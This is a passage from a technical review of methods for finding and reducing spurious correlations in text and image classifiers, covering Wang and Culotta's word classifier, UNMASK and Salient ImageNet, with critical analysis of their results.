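The word classifier would rank a random spurious word above a random genuine one about 78% of the time for film reviews, but only about two-thirds of the time for Kindle reviews. Both rates are well above chance, but using the classifier to delete words automatically would also remove many genuine ones.

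The word classifier transfers between datasets because it learns about matches rather than about particular words. One trained on Kindle reviews correctly gave "Spielberg", "Russian", "culture" and "cinema" a high probability of being spurious in film reviews, and gave "refreshing", "heartbreaking", "wonderful" and "fun" lower probabilities. Its predictions differed from the annotators' labels for "unique" and "ages". A team could therefore label words once and reuse the classifier on similar data, although the researchers tested transfer only between datasets with the same task.

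The text and the table of the paper's preprint disagree about the toxicity results. In the text, Wang and Culotta report that transfer works well except for tweets, where the score is 6% lower, and they suspect that the low quality of the writing is the cause. In the table, the score for tweets rises by 0.058 and the score for Wikipedia comments falls by 0.097. The change for tweets matches the text in size but not direction, so the two scores for tweets may have been swapped in the table, or the researchers may have misread it. Either way, the text doesn't mention the largest drop in the table, which is for comments. With this many words, a standard formula gives a sampling error of about 0.03 to 0.05 for each AUC, so most differences between the two columns could be due to chance.

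Wang and Culotta attribute many of the errors to small samples, because some genuine words didn't appear often enough to have good matches. Small samples can't fully explain the Kindle result. That dataset had about 92 matched sentences per listed word, compared with 24 to 27 in the others, yet it had the lowest AUC when the word classifier was trained on the same data.

The words the classifier ranked as most genuine for film reviews were "refreshing", "horrible", "uninspired", "strength" and "exhilarating". For Kindle reviews they were "omg", "definitely", "draw", "returned" and "halfway". "Returned" and "halfway" are defensible, since readers who dislike a book may return it or stop halfway through. "Definitely" is harder to defend, and *Enhancing Model Robustness and Fairness with Causality* (Wang, Shu and Culotta, 2021) later used it as an example of a spurious word in sentiment classification.

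Cheng and colleagues got weaker results when they ran a version of the method on the same four datasets as a baseline for their own. They had it select as many words as the annotators had marked as spurious, then measured the share of its selections that the annotators had also marked. The share was 32% for film reviews (random selection from the labelled words would give about 34%), 37% for Kindle reviews (about 54%), 55% for Wikipedia comments (about 35%) and 74% for tweets (about 62%). If the method could also select unlabelled words from the list, chance would be lower, but still about 44% for Kindle. Researchers often tune a baseline less carefully than their own method, so this is only weak evidence against Wang and Culotta's, but the result for film reviews is hard to reconcile with an AUC of 0.776.

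### What happened when they removed the words

The practical purpose of sorting words is to improve the text classifier. Wang and Culotta removed words from it one at a time, starting with those most likely to be spurious, and measured its performance as they went. They tested it on the minority group and the majority group, where a spurious word points to the right label, as in a positive sentence that mentions Spielberg. They sampled the same number of sentences for each listed word so common words would not dominate the result.

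Removing words raised the AUC on the minority group by up to 20 points for film reviews and up to 30 points for Kindle reviews. It lowered the AUC on the majority group by about 20 points for both. Combined performance on the two groups gradually fell because the majority group contained more sentences.

Some loss on the majority group is to be expected, because "Spielberg" helps there for the same reason that it misleads elsewhere. Whether removing it improves overall accuracy depends on the sizes of the groups. If the minority group makes up a share *m* of the test sentences, overall accuracy rises only when

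m × (gain on the minority group) > (1 − m) × (loss on the majority group)

Suppose that removing the spurious words raises accuracy from 50% to 70% on the minority group and lowers it from 90% to 80% on the majority group. If the minority group is a fifth of the data, overall accuracy falls from 82% to 78%. It would rise only if the minority group were more than a third of the data. A developer who expects future reviews to resemble the training data would therefore get better accuracy on average by keeping the spurious words. A developer who expects the data to change, or who wants to avoid flagging harmless comments about an ethnic group, may accept the lower overall accuracy.

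Wang and Culotta compared several ways to choose the words:

- **An oracle** removed the words that annotators had marked as spurious, in random order. This is the best possible choice only by the annotators' own standard, and the same labels were used to train and score the word classifier.
- **A random baseline** removed listed words without regard to whether they were spurious. For film reviews, the word classifier's order did substantially better on the minority group. For Kindle reviews, a word classifier trained on film reviews did better than one trained on Kindle reviews, as it had in the AUC test.
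- **A sentiment lexicon** kept only words that appeared in published lists of 2,724 positive and 5,078 negative words. Its scores were about 0.05 to 0.2 lower than those of the proposed method.

A general word list is a poor substitute for labels specific to the dataset. The lexicon lacked "typo", which is a real complaint in a Kindle review. Sentiment also differs from toxicity, so a word like "unhappy" can be negative without being toxic.

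The researchers also tried a method from Sagawa and colleagues, which discards majority-group examples from the training data until the two groups are the same size. The method requires knowing in advance which words are spurious. A word classifier could supply that information, so the two methods could be combined.

For toxicity, removing words raised accuracy on the minority group by up to 20 points for Wikipedia comments and 30 points for tweets. These gains are harder to interpret because every sentence in that group was non-toxic, so a classifier that labelled everything non-toxic would score 100% on it. Removing any word associated with toxicity, including a real insult, tends to make the classifier label more sentences non-toxic. The gains therefore mean little unless they are compared with the losses on the majority group, where every sentence was toxic.

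### Rare words, jokes and other difficult cases

A treatment effect based on a few sentences is unstable. If a word appears in five sentences, changing the label of one matched sentence changes the word's average treatment effect by 0.4. Cheng and colleagues therefore computed effects only for words that appeared in more than ten sentences. But a rare word can be a harmful shortcut, like the actor's name that Eshuijs and colleagues planted in 0.1% of their training reviews. In a dataset the size of Wang and Culotta's film reviews, 0.1% would be about eleven sentences.

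The method also gives each word a single label, whatever its context, which is a weakness Wang and Culotta criticise in sentiment lexicons. Their example is "joke", which is positive in a sentence about someone who tells funny jokes and negative in "This movie is a joke". Suppose half the sentences with "joke" are positive and have negative matches, while the other half are negative and have positive matches. The pairs contribute 2 and −2 equally often, so the average treatment effect is 0, just as it would be for a word that never affected sentiment. The word would probably not reach the annotators, because the text classifier would give it a coefficient near 0.

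Negation causes a related problem because the text classifier counts words separately. It gives "funny" the same weight whether or not "not" comes before it. Matching can also underestimate the effect of a genuine word when the sentence contains others. If a review calls a film "excellent and marvelous", a matched sentence without "excellent" may still be positive because of "marvelous".

Removing a word from an additive classifier is simple because its coefficient is removed too, but retraining can then give a related word a larger coefficient. For example, this can happen to "Steven" if it remains in the vocabulary after "Spielberg" is removed. To prevent this, the word classifier would have to identify both words as spurious.

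Wang and Culotta suggest that other explanation methods could supply the list of strong words for more complex models. The quality of that list would depend on the importance score. These models have no single coefficient to delete for a word, but one could hide the word in every text and retrain the network, as Cheng and colleagues did when they replaced suspected words with a blank token. The network might still infer the hidden word from its context.

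### Using the genuine words instead

In a follow-up paper, *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, Wang and Culotta (2020) focused on finding genuine words. For each strong word, they searched for the most similar context with the opposite label and treated the word as genuine if the similarity was above 0.95. For example, "Fantastic film" and "Terrible film" have identical contexts once the first word is removed, so the similarity is 1.

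This rule requires no labelled words. Annotators judged 27 of the 32 words it selected from film reviews to be genuine, and 19 of the 23 it selected from Kindle reviews. However, they found between 65 and 80 genuine words among the strongest words in each dataset, so the rule found only roughly a quarter to two-fifths of them.

The researchers used these words to generate new training examples. A program replaced every genuine word in a sentence with an antonym and reversed the label. "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" is a negative sentence, so the program added "This was a free book that sounded interesting to me" as a positive one. "Free" had been associated with negative reviews, but it now appeared in more positive examples. Its coefficient went from −1.41 to −0.919, although nobody had marked it as spurious. The coefficient of "terrible" went from −1.283 to −2.336.

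They then tested the new classifiers on ordinary reviews and on versions that people had edited to reverse the sentiment. The table gives the accuracy for full-length film reviews and for sentences from Kindle reviews.

| Examples added to the training data | Film reviews, original | Film reviews, edited | Kindle, original | Kindle, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.816 | 0.615 | 0.888 | 0.514 |
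| Antonym swaps, genuine words found automatically | 0.742 | 0.744 | 0.866 | 0.624 |
| Antonym swaps, genuine words people chose from the strongest words | 0.760 | 0.818 | 0.882 | 0.662 |
| Antonym swaps, genuine words people chose from the whole vocabulary | 0.773 | 0.857 | 0.752 | 0.720 |
| Reviews edited by people | 0.818 | 0.869 | not tested | not tested |

The automatic method improved accuracy on the edited reviews, but labels from people improved it further. For film reviews, a list of 282 genuine words did almost as well as 1,707 reviews that people had rewritten. Most of the benefit came from about the first 100 words. The pattern was broadly similar for an LSTM, so it doesn't depend on an additive classifier. With the longest word list, the LSTM's accuracy on edited Kindle reviews rose from 0.642 to 0.840.

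Most of these classifiers became less accurate on the original reviews. Wang and Culotta attribute this to the new classifiers relying less on spurious correlations, which still help on the original test data. But for film reviews, the examples that people wrote improved accuracy on edited reviews the most and did not lower it on the originals. Automatic swaps may therefore lower accuracy partly because they produce clumsy or mislabelled sentences. Replacing "boring" with "interesting" usually works, but dictionary antonyms don't always fit the sentence.

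Wang and colleagues then tested whether it is better to remove spurious words or to make the classifier rely on them less. Training often includes a penalty on large coefficients. They used a different penalty for each type of word:

total loss = prediction error + (λ_c/|C|) Σ w² + (λ_s/|S|) Σ w² + (λ_r/|R|) Σ w²

*C*, *S* and *R* are the sets of genuine, spurious and remaining words, and each sum adds up the squared coefficients *w* of the words in one set. A larger λ pushes the coefficients in its set closer to 0. The table compares the accuracy of ordinary training, removal and two kinds of penalty.

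| Method | Film reviews, original | Film reviews, edited | Kindle, original | Kindle, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (same penalty for all words) | 0.845 | 0.567 | 0.853 | 0.412 |
| Removing spurious words | 0.835 | 0.633 | 0.850 | 0.510 |
| Penalising only spurious words | 0.838 | 0.634 | 0.857 | 0.545 |
| Penalising every word not marked as genuine | 0.843 | 0.700 | 0.855 | 0.641 |

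For film reviews, penalising spurious words was about as effective as removing them. Penalising every word not marked as genuine worked much better, probably because it also reduces reliance on spurious words that nobody has labelled. It barely reduced accuracy on the original reviews. The researchers chose the penalties using other edited reviews, which a developer may not have, but they report that one fixed setting achieved at least 97% of the best accuracy.

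For these experiments, two students labelled the words by hand, including genuine words from the whole vocabulary. Wang and colleagues considered using the earlier word classifier and the matching rule, but wrote that each had drawbacks and that they wanted to keep errors from automatic labelling out of the comparison.

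## Sorting features without labelling them by hand

Wang and Culotta's method needs people to label words, and a new kind of task would need new labels. Other researchers have looked for replacements for the annotators, such as a second dataset, a language model that has not yet learned the task, or one that can follow written instructions. None of these comes with word labels, so each method needs an assumption about how its replacement can help separate genuine features from spurious ones.

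### Comparing a word's importance across datasets

*Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) builds a three-step method on the idea that a word of praise should matter in reviews of almost anything, but a director's name should matter only in film reviews. The paper applies the method to short film-review sentences from SST-2, Yelp reviews, many of them of restaurants, and Amazon reviews of kitchen products.

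The method begins by scoring how important each word is to a BERT-based sentiment classifier. BERT adds a special token to each text, and the classifier makes its prediction from the final representation of that token. The researchers therefore use the attention weight *a* that this token gives to each word, averaged over the attention heads. They multiply it by the probability of the predicted label and add a minus sign if that label is negative:

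ã = a · p(positive) if the prediction is positive, and ã = −a · p(negative) otherwise

They average these values for each word *t* to get ā_t, divide by the total for the vocabulary, take the logarithm, and subtract a penalty for rare words:

I_t = ā_t / Σ_v ā_v

Î_t = log(I_t) − λ / log(1 + c_t)

Here *c_t* is the number of times the word appears, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, a word that appeared only two or three times could reach the top of the list by chance.

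These formulas don't work for every word. "Dreadful" appears mostly in sentences that the classifier labels negative, so its average is below zero. If the total for the vocabulary is positive, *I_t* is also negative and has no real logarithm. A programmer could drop such words, ignore the minus sign, or rank positive and negative words separately, and each choice would produce a different list. The highest-ranked words for SST-2 were "terrific", "impeccable", "exhilarating" and other words of praise, which is consistent with dropping the negative ones.

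The paper also gives two versions of the average. The formula in the text divides by the number of words in the whole collection, so common words score higher just because they are common. The algorithm divides by the number of times the word being scored appears. The penalty for rare words makes more sense with the algorithm's version.

Next, the researchers run the same classifier on two datasets, A and B. They rescale the scores on each to run from 0 to 1, and subtract:

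Ĩ_t = (Î_t − min Î) / (max Î − min Î)

difference = Ĩ_t on A − Ĩ_t on B

In an invented example, "Spielberg" scores 0.9 on film reviews and 0.1 on restaurant reviews, while "great" scores 0.95 and 0.90. The differences are 0.8 and 0.05, so "Spielberg" is listed as a likely shortcut for film reviews and "great" is not. But "delicious" might score 0.9 on restaurant reviews and 0.1 on film reviews, so it would be listed as a likely shortcut too. The comparison can't distinguish a shortcut from a genuinely predictive word that people use in only one domain.

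### Replacing words with synonyms

The third step is meant to remove genuine words like "delicious" from the list. For each listed word, the researchers collect synonyms from a set of word vectors, from the dictionary database WordNet and from DBpedia, a database of facts taken from Wikipedia. They replace the word with its synonyms in every sentence that contains it and measure how much the classifier's accuracy changes. If the change is small, they treat the word as genuine and remove it. Replacing "bread" with "loaf" in a complaint about a bread container changed the prediction from negative to positive, so "bread" stayed on the list.

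This step measures whether the classifier treats similar words alike, not whether it should use them at all. If a toxicity classifier flags any comment naming a religion, replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" would not change its predictions, so the method would treat both words as genuine. A genuine word such as "delicious" could also fail the test if the classifier had not learned "scrumptious".

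The table gives the share of the top 50 words after each step that human annotators judged to be shortcuts.

| Dataset | Importance only | After comparing datasets | After replacing synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (films) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Yelp | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Amazon Kitchen | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For kitchen products, the list consisted mostly of brands and objects such as "Cuisinart" and "utensils" from the start, so there was little left to sort. Film reviews were much harder. Comparing datasets raised the number of words in the top 50 that annotators accepted as shortcuts only from one to two, and replacing synonyms raised it to 16. Some of the accepted words are debatable, since "recycled" and "sitcom" can be complaints about a film. These figures also don't show how many shortcuts the method missed.

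The researchers also ran tests on biographies labelled by occupation, where words that reveal a person's gender are an obvious shortcut. Six of the ten highest-ranked words revealed gender, and nine of a set of twelve such words appeared in the top 50. This is a useful check because the list of suspect words didn't depend on annotators' opinions of the output.

Wang, Sridhar and colleagues masked shortcuts to stop the classifier from using them, but the gains were small. They masked only words that people had confirmed, so the method shortens the list people have to read but doesn't eliminate it. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, point out that forcing a classifier to ignore a feature, as masking does, is counterproductive if the feature has some real effect on the label. They instead estimate the size of that effect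 and train the classifier to give the feature about that much influence.

### When both datasets share the bias

Comparing datasets also only works if at least one of them lacks the spurious correlation. Ravuru and Srivastava argue that this is rarely true when the datasets come from similar annotation procedures. In NLI, for example, if the crowd workers behind both datasets tended to put "never" in contradictions, the word will be important in both and will look genuine. Toxicity datasets have a related problem, because the same groups may face harassment on many websites.

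Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, use a second dataset to find where a classifier fails. They hide the words of a text one at a time, starting with those that have the lowest integrated-gradients scores, and stop when the prediction changes. The words that were still visible just before the change form a pattern with the predicted label. In one example, hiding the other words leaves "don't" and "like", which lead to the label "negative". The researchers classify a pattern as a shortcut if it meets three conditions:

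- On the second dataset, the classifier gives the pattern's label to more than half of the texts that contain its words.
- On the original dataset, that label is right more than 70% of the time when the classifier gives it to such texts.
- On the second dataset, the classifier does worse on texts that contain the words than on the dataset as a whole.

The third condition uses the F1 score, which combines the share of a label's examples that a classifier finds with how often it is right when it gives that label. For NLI, the method recovered the known link between "never" in the hypothesis and the contradiction label, and found a new link between "soon" and the neutral label.

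The researchers also tested a sentiment classifier trained on tweets, using Amazon reviews as the second dataset. The results are stranger because nearly all the shortcuts they found were sentiment words, including "worst", "Excellent" and "Perfect". "Excellent" is clearly a genuine word to most people and by Wang and Culotta's test. The classifier labelled 96.2% of the Amazon reviews containing "Excellent" as positive, and its F1 score on these reviews was 7.2 points below its overall score.

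The likely cause is that many Amazon reviews with a neutral label contain both praise and complaints, and the classifier responds to only one of them. Neglecting the rest of the review is a real fault, but the classifier is correct to count "excellent" as praise. Mixed reviews are also harder to classify than average, so the lower score doesn't show that the word caused the errors. Haraguchi and colleagues see an advantage in nobody having to judge whether a pattern is irrational, but someone still has to choose the second dataset. If that dataset had contained few mixed reviews, "Excellent" might not have been on the list.

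### Comparing the classifier with a model or reader that has not learned the task

Developers often make a text classifier by fine-tuning, which means further training a language model on labelled examples after it has learned from a large body of ordinary text. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* compares the fine-tuned model against the original. Before fine-tuning, the words closest to "movie" in the model's internal representation included "film", "music" and "picture". The researchers then fine-tuned the model on Amazon reviews selected so that "movie" went with negative labels. Afterwards, the closest words included "disappointing", "fooled" and "wasted".

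To turn this into a score, they take a word's 100 nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning and measure how much the classifier's average prediction for them changes. "Movie" scored 67.4 after training on the selected reviews and 0.09 after training on an unbiased sample. "Film", which had no planted correlation, scored 0.03 in both cases.

The results were less clear for correlations that nobody had planted. Three people judged whether each high-scoring word was causally related to the label, and the majority decided. By this standard, 53% of the top 50 words for SST-2 were spurious, compared with 32% for the method of Wang, Sridhar and colleagues. The share was 40% for Amazon reviews and 43% for a collection of toxic and harmless comments. The words judged spurious for toxicity included "Canada", but also "monkeys" and "animals", which people use as insults.

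The method assumes that the original model is free of the bias because it has never seen the task's labels. If the model had already absorbed the bias from ordinary text, fine-tuning would cause no change and the score would miss it. In the researchers' examples, the neighbours of "black" already included "racist" before fine-tuning, which hints at this problem. The score could also be high for words that are neutral in general but genuine evidence in a particular dataset. For instance, a good classifier of Kindle reviews should move "returned" closer to words of complaint.

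The comparison may be more useful for training than for sorting features. The researchers limited how much fine-tuning could change the model, without listing any suspect words. The best version of this method raised accuracy from 53.3% to 92.9% on Amazon reviews where the planted correlation no longer held. On reviews where the correlation still held, accuracy fell only from 95.7% to 94.2%.

Ren and Xiong (2023), in *HuaSLIM*, compare the classifier's attention with that of a human reader. They start from a standard measure of how strongly a word *t* goes with a label *y*:

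p(t, y) · log(p(y | t) / p(y))

These probabilities normally come from word counts. Ren and Xiong replace the counts with attention, so a word contributes more when it receives more attention. They calculate the measure once with the network's attention and once with human attention, then rescale both sets of scores to between 0 and 1. If a word scores *N* with the network's attention and *H* with human attention, its shortcut degree is (N − H)/N. For example, a word with a network score of 0.8 and a human score of 0.2 has a shortcut degree of 0.75.

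However, the "human attention" is simulated. EZ-Reader, a program that models eye movements, estimates how long a reader would look at each word. That time depends largely on how long, common and predictable the word is. Readers often skip short, common words such as "not", even though "not" can reverse the correct label. There is also no reason for EZ-Reader's estimates for the same sentence to change when the task changes from judging sentiment to judging toxicity. Ren and Xiong report better accuracy on ordinary and altered test sets. But they also trained the network to imitate the simulated attention, so the improvement isn't direct evidence that the scores separate spurious words from genuine ones.

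### Asking a language model to propose and test features

Ravuru and Srivastava give most of the annotators' work to language models that can follow instructions. Their program, UNMASK, also goes beyond single words. It has four stages:

1. **Proposing features.** GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, receives a description of the task and batches of examples without their labels. It proposes patterns that recur in the examples but are not logically necessary for the task. It writes each one as a line of computer code that returns true or false for any text.
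2. **Filtering by statistics.** The program runs the code on 5,000 labelled examples and keeps patterns that go with one label. The link must also hold in the 30% of examples that the program sets aside for checking.
3. **Screening for reliance.** The program looks at examples in which the pattern suggests the wrong label. It keeps the pattern if the classifier predicts that wrong label more often than when the pattern is absent.
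4. **Editing.** GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label. The code checks that the pattern has gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label. The pattern passes if removing it lowers the classifier's probability for the suspect label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

For MNLI, a standard NLI dataset, GPT-4o generated 625 patterns. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172, and the researchers kept the ten with the best statistics. When they later repeated the search with an open-weight model, its output included nine of those ten patterns, so the list doesn't depend heavily on one company's model.

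The statistical filter uses the odds ratio. When the premise contained "always", "all" or "every" and the hypothesis contained "never", "none" or "no", 83% of examples were contradictions, or odds of about 5 to 1. About a third of the other examples were contradictions, or odds of about 1 to 2. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of about 10 (the exact figure was 10.01).

These are the ten cues mentioned earlier. The editing stage confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows five of the ten. "Coverage" is the share of the label's examples that contain the pattern. The last number is the average change in the label's probability after the edit, in percentage points.

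| Pattern | Label | Confirmed for | Odds ratio | Coverage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis share more than two words | Entailment | Both | 3.49 | 88.5% | −15.0 |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | Both | 3.26 | 9.1% | −11.1 |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | Both | 2.86 | 31.6% | −7.9 |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | BERT only | 5.39 | 4.2% | −6.8 |
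| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | Neither | 10.01 | 1.0% | −7.4 |

The test did not confirm that either model relies on the pattern with the highest odds ratio, the only pattern that failed for both. This is only weak evidence that a model can ignore a strong correlation, because the pattern is rare and the test therefore used only 27 edited examples. The average drop of 7.4 points was larger than for two patterns that the test confirmed for BERT. The researchers calculated that a test of this size had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they measured.

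Word overlap had a modest odds ratio but the largest effect, and it appeared in most entailment examples. Training may favour a common weak cue over a strong one that is rare.

### Using the features in place of hand-labelled groups

The toxicity experiment used CivilComments, a dataset of online comments with labels for eight identity groups. UNMASK didn't use the identity labels, but six of its ten features contained names of these groups, covering all but "male" and "female". The other features included frequent use of "you" and insults such as "idiot". The editing stage confirmed all ten features for both models, although the interjection feature failed for BERT in a stricter test that removed one feature at a time.

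The researchers then used the features to reduce BERT's reliance on shortcuts. They grouped the training comments by whether each feature was present and whether the comment was toxic, then took equal numbers from each group. They retrained only the classifier's last layer on this balanced set. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 58.97% to 71.84%, while overall accuracy fell from 92.59% to 90.99%.

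An earlier study that used hand-labelled groups reached 70.1% in the worst group. The new figure varied by about two points between training runs, so the two results are effectively equal. Matching the hand-labelled result is still impressive, because labelling the identities in hundreds of thousands of comments is a lot of work.

Simpler ways of finding features performed worse with the same retraining method. A list of the ten single words most associated with toxicity reached 64.80%, and applying the statistical filter to such words raised this to 68.19%. Features proposed by GPT-4o reached 65.10% without the filter, so both the proposals and the filter seem to help.

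The advantage depends on how one uses the features, though. Another method trains the classifier alongside a small model that uses only the suspect features. With that method, the list of single words reached 69.34% and UNMASK's features 65.96%. In that experiment, UNMASK's features made the classifier more accurate on harmless comments about each of the eight groups and less accurate on toxic ones. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute this to a weaker link between identity and toxicity. Another possible cause is that their features included insults, which are real evidence of toxicity.

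### What an edit that preserves the label can measure

The treatment of insults raises a question about what the editing stage tests, and the experiment on film reviews shows the problem more clearly. None of its 13 features passed, five from SST-2 and eight from IMDB. All were based on sentiment words or phrases. One, for example, was true if a review contained "superb", "excellent" or "wonderful". Removing them changed BERT's predictions by an average of only 0.26 percentage points on SST-2 and 0.67 on IMDB.

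Ravuru and Srivastava had expected the features to fail, and they take the result as a sign that the test works. In an appendix, they go further and describe the words as correlations that the models "have learned to ignore", but the experiment doesn't support this claim.

The earlier example of an additive classifier shows why. With the same invented coefficients, including 1.5 for "wonderful" and 0.9 for "Spielberg", the classifier gives "A wonderful, moving Spielberg film" a score of 3.5 and a 0.971 probability of being positive.

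The editor can remove "Spielberg" by writing "A wonderful, moving film", which is still positive without adding anything. The probability falls by 4 percentage points.

When removing "wonderful", the editor must keep the review just as clearly positive without simply swapping in a synonym, so the editor might write "A moving Spielberg film that I would happily watch again". If the classifier gives the new phrase a total of 1.4, the score falls only to 3.4 and the probability to 0.968. The drop is 0.3 percentage points, far below the threshold of 3, although "wonderful" has a larger coefficient than "Spielberg".

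In general, the edit measures the sum of two effects:

change in score = − (effect of the removed feature) + (effect of what the edit adds to preserve the label)

For a spurious feature, the second term can be zero, because the correct label doesn't depend on the feature. For a genuine feature, the new text has to supply similar evidence. If the classifier recognises that evidence, the two terms roughly cancel, however much the classifier relied on the original word. (In a long review, the editor may not need to add anything because other praise remains, but that praise also keeps the prediction from changing.)

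A result near zero therefore has at least two explanations. The classifier may not use "wonderful", or it may use "wonderful" and other praise in the same way. Another experiment favours the second. When the researchers erased the information about the eight IMDB features from BERT's internal representation, accuracy fell from 92.07% to 72.22%. Their erasure method is crude and probably removed much of the general information about sentiment too, but such a large drop would be surprising if BERT did not use what these words express. All the sentiment experiments used one model and one training run.

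The test can still separate "wonderful" from "Spielberg", but it does so using information from the judge of the edited text. Qwen3-32B decides whether the new review is still positive, so it has to distinguish praise, which makes a review positive, from a director's name, which does not. A judge that counted a review as positive only if it mentioned a famous director would reject "A wonderful, moving film" and accept the same sentence with "Scorsese" in it. If the classifier also favoured Scorsese, the edits would show no reliance on "Spielberg", and the test would treat the name as it now treats "wonderful". UNMASK has replaced people who label words with a language model that labels texts, but both kinds of labelling require an understanding of the task.

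### Where the edits and the judge go wrong

The cancellation can fail for a genuine feature when the classifier doesn't recognise the new evidence. This may have happened with insults in CivilComments. Removing words such as "idiot" and "stupid" from toxic comments lowered BERT's probability for the toxic label by 66.8 percentage points, the largest effect of all ten features. The edited comments were supposed to remain toxic, and a person who checked 50 of the dataset's edits agreed with the label for 49. If those edits are typical, BERT relies heavily on explicit insults and misses hostility that people express in other words, but this doesn't make "idiot" a spurious feature. The edits also removed other suspect features from the same comments, so the insults may not account for the whole drop.

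The same test therefore flagged insults as spurious but not words of praise, although both are direct evidence for their labels. The difference is probably due to how well BERT handles the replacements. Being flagged shows that the classifier depends on a feature more than on its replacement, which is useful to know. Calling the feature spurious also requires trusting GPT-4o's first-stage judgement that the feature isn't necessary for the task.

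Negation in NLI is an intermediate case. In one of the paper's examples, the premise states that temples in Nepal may take the form of a pagoda, and the hypothesis denies this "because no one knows this construction style". The edited hypothesis states that the temples "cannot use the pagoda form because this construction style is unknown". The code for negation words looks for "no", "not" and "can't", among others, but not "cannot", so it counts the negation as removed. A human reader would see that the edit replaced one negation with another, as it more or less had to in order to preserve the contradiction. If many edits were like this, the measured drop of 7.9 points would understate how much BERT relies on negation in general.

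Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first two stages on RewardBench2, a dataset for testing reward models. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model to answer better. Each example contains a question, an answer marked as chosen and others marked as rejected. In the part that tests whether answers stay on topic, answers of more than 300 words tended to be rejected (odds ratio 6.39). In the mathematics part, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" was associated with chosen answers (odds ratio 22.7). In the part on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns passed the filter.

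The researchers didn't test whether any reward model relies on these patterns, so the results describe only the data. They also didn't edit the answers to remove a pattern, so no judge checked whether an answer would still be the better one without it. The strongest pattern, with an odds ratio of 161, was refusing a request for personal information. It came from the part of the dataset that tests safety, where such a refusal may be what makes an answer better.

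## Labelling the internal features of a model

The methods described so far list features that a person can write down, such as a word, a phrase or a line of code. Photographs have no equivalent, because the classifier receives them as grids of pixel values and no single pixel is evidence that an image shows a duck. But a trained network computes its own features as it makes a prediction, and some of these respond to recognisable things such as feathers or water. People can look at what an internal feature responds to and label it much as they would label a word.

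The last step of most image classifiers makes this easier. The network first turns an image into a list of numbers, the outputs of the neurons in its second-to-last layer. It then scores each class with an additive classifier like Wang and Culotta's, where neurons replace words and weights replace coefficients.

### Choosing neurons and asking people about them

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, applied this idea to ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 classes and about 1,300 training images for each. Their network had 2,048 neurons in the relevant layer, far too many for people to inspect for every class. They therefore scored the importance of each neuron *j* for each class *i*:

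IVᵢⱼ = r̄ⱼ(i) · wᵢⱼ

Here r̄ⱼ(i) is the neuron's average output over the training images that the network assigns to class *i*, and wᵢⱼ is the neuron's weight for that class. Suppose a neuron has an average output of 0.8 on images the network assigns to "drake" and a weight of 0.5 for that class, so it contributes 0.4 to the score. A neuron with a weight of 0.9 but an average output of 0.1 contributes 0.09. Singla and Feizi kept the five neurons with the highest importance for each class.

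An earlier method favoured neurons that helped to predict the network's mistakes. Singla and Feizi rejected this approach because a spurious feature can lead a network to the right answer on every available image, leaving no mistakes to learn from.

They took the neurons from a "robust" network, which had been through adversarial training, meaning that it learned from images altered slightly to mislead it. Earlier studies had found that neurons in such networks tend to respond to things people can recognise. For each pair of a class and a neuron, paid online workers saw:

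- the five images assigned to the class that produced the highest output from the neuron
- a heatmap of each image, showing where the neuron responded
- an amplified version of each image, which a program had altered step by step to raise the neuron's output.

The amplified image helps when a heatmap covers two things at once. In one example, the heatmap covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it, and the amplified image showed that the neuron responded to the wires.

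The workers also saw a definition of the class and three example photographs, then chose whether the highlighted region was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. Five workers judged each pair. The feature counted as spurious if most of them chose "separate object" or "background", and as core, or genuine, if most chose "main object".

The study covered 232 classes with five neurons each, or 1,160 pairs. The workers judged 160 of these pairs to be spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious feature. Singla and Feizi had chosen classes on which networks did especially well or badly, so these proportions may not hold for ImageNet as a whole. Spurious features were more common among the fourth and fifth neurons for a class than among the top three, so inspecting more neurons would probably have revealed more.

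### From a label to a test of reliance

Each label was based on only five images. To find the same features in more images, Singla and Feizi took, for each neuron, the 65 training images of the class that produced the neuron's highest outputs. They asked workers to compare the heatmaps of the top five and bottom five of these images. For 152 of the 160 spurious features (95%), most workers said the heatmaps focused on the same thing. The heatmaps could therefore serve as rough outlines of the features. The full dataset contained 52,521 images.

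The next question was whether classifiers relied on these features. Singla and Feizi tested this by adding random noise to the part of the image that the heatmap highlighted:

x′ = x + σ(z ⊙ m)

Here *x* is the image, *z* is random noise, and *m* is the heatmap, with values from 0 to 1. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so the noise falls mostly on the highlighted region. The number σ sets the strength of the noise. At the chosen value of 0.25, a person can still see what the image shows, so a sensible prediction shouldn't change. Blacking out the region would have removed the feature more completely, but training images rarely contain black patches, so a drop in accuracy might only reflect the unfamiliar input.

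The clearest example was the class "drake" (a male duck). An ordinary network, not the robust one that supplied the neurons, labelled 95.4% of the training images correctly. Adding noise to either of the two spurious features, which included water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points (27 of 65 images), while adding noise to any of the three core features, which included the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points (3 of 65).

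This comparison isn't quite fair, because the heatmaps of the spurious features result in more total noise. In an appendix, Singla and Feizi raised the noise on the core features until the total was similar for both kinds. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for drakes and two other birds. For classes with several core or spurious features, it gives the largest drop among the core features and the smallest among the spurious ones.

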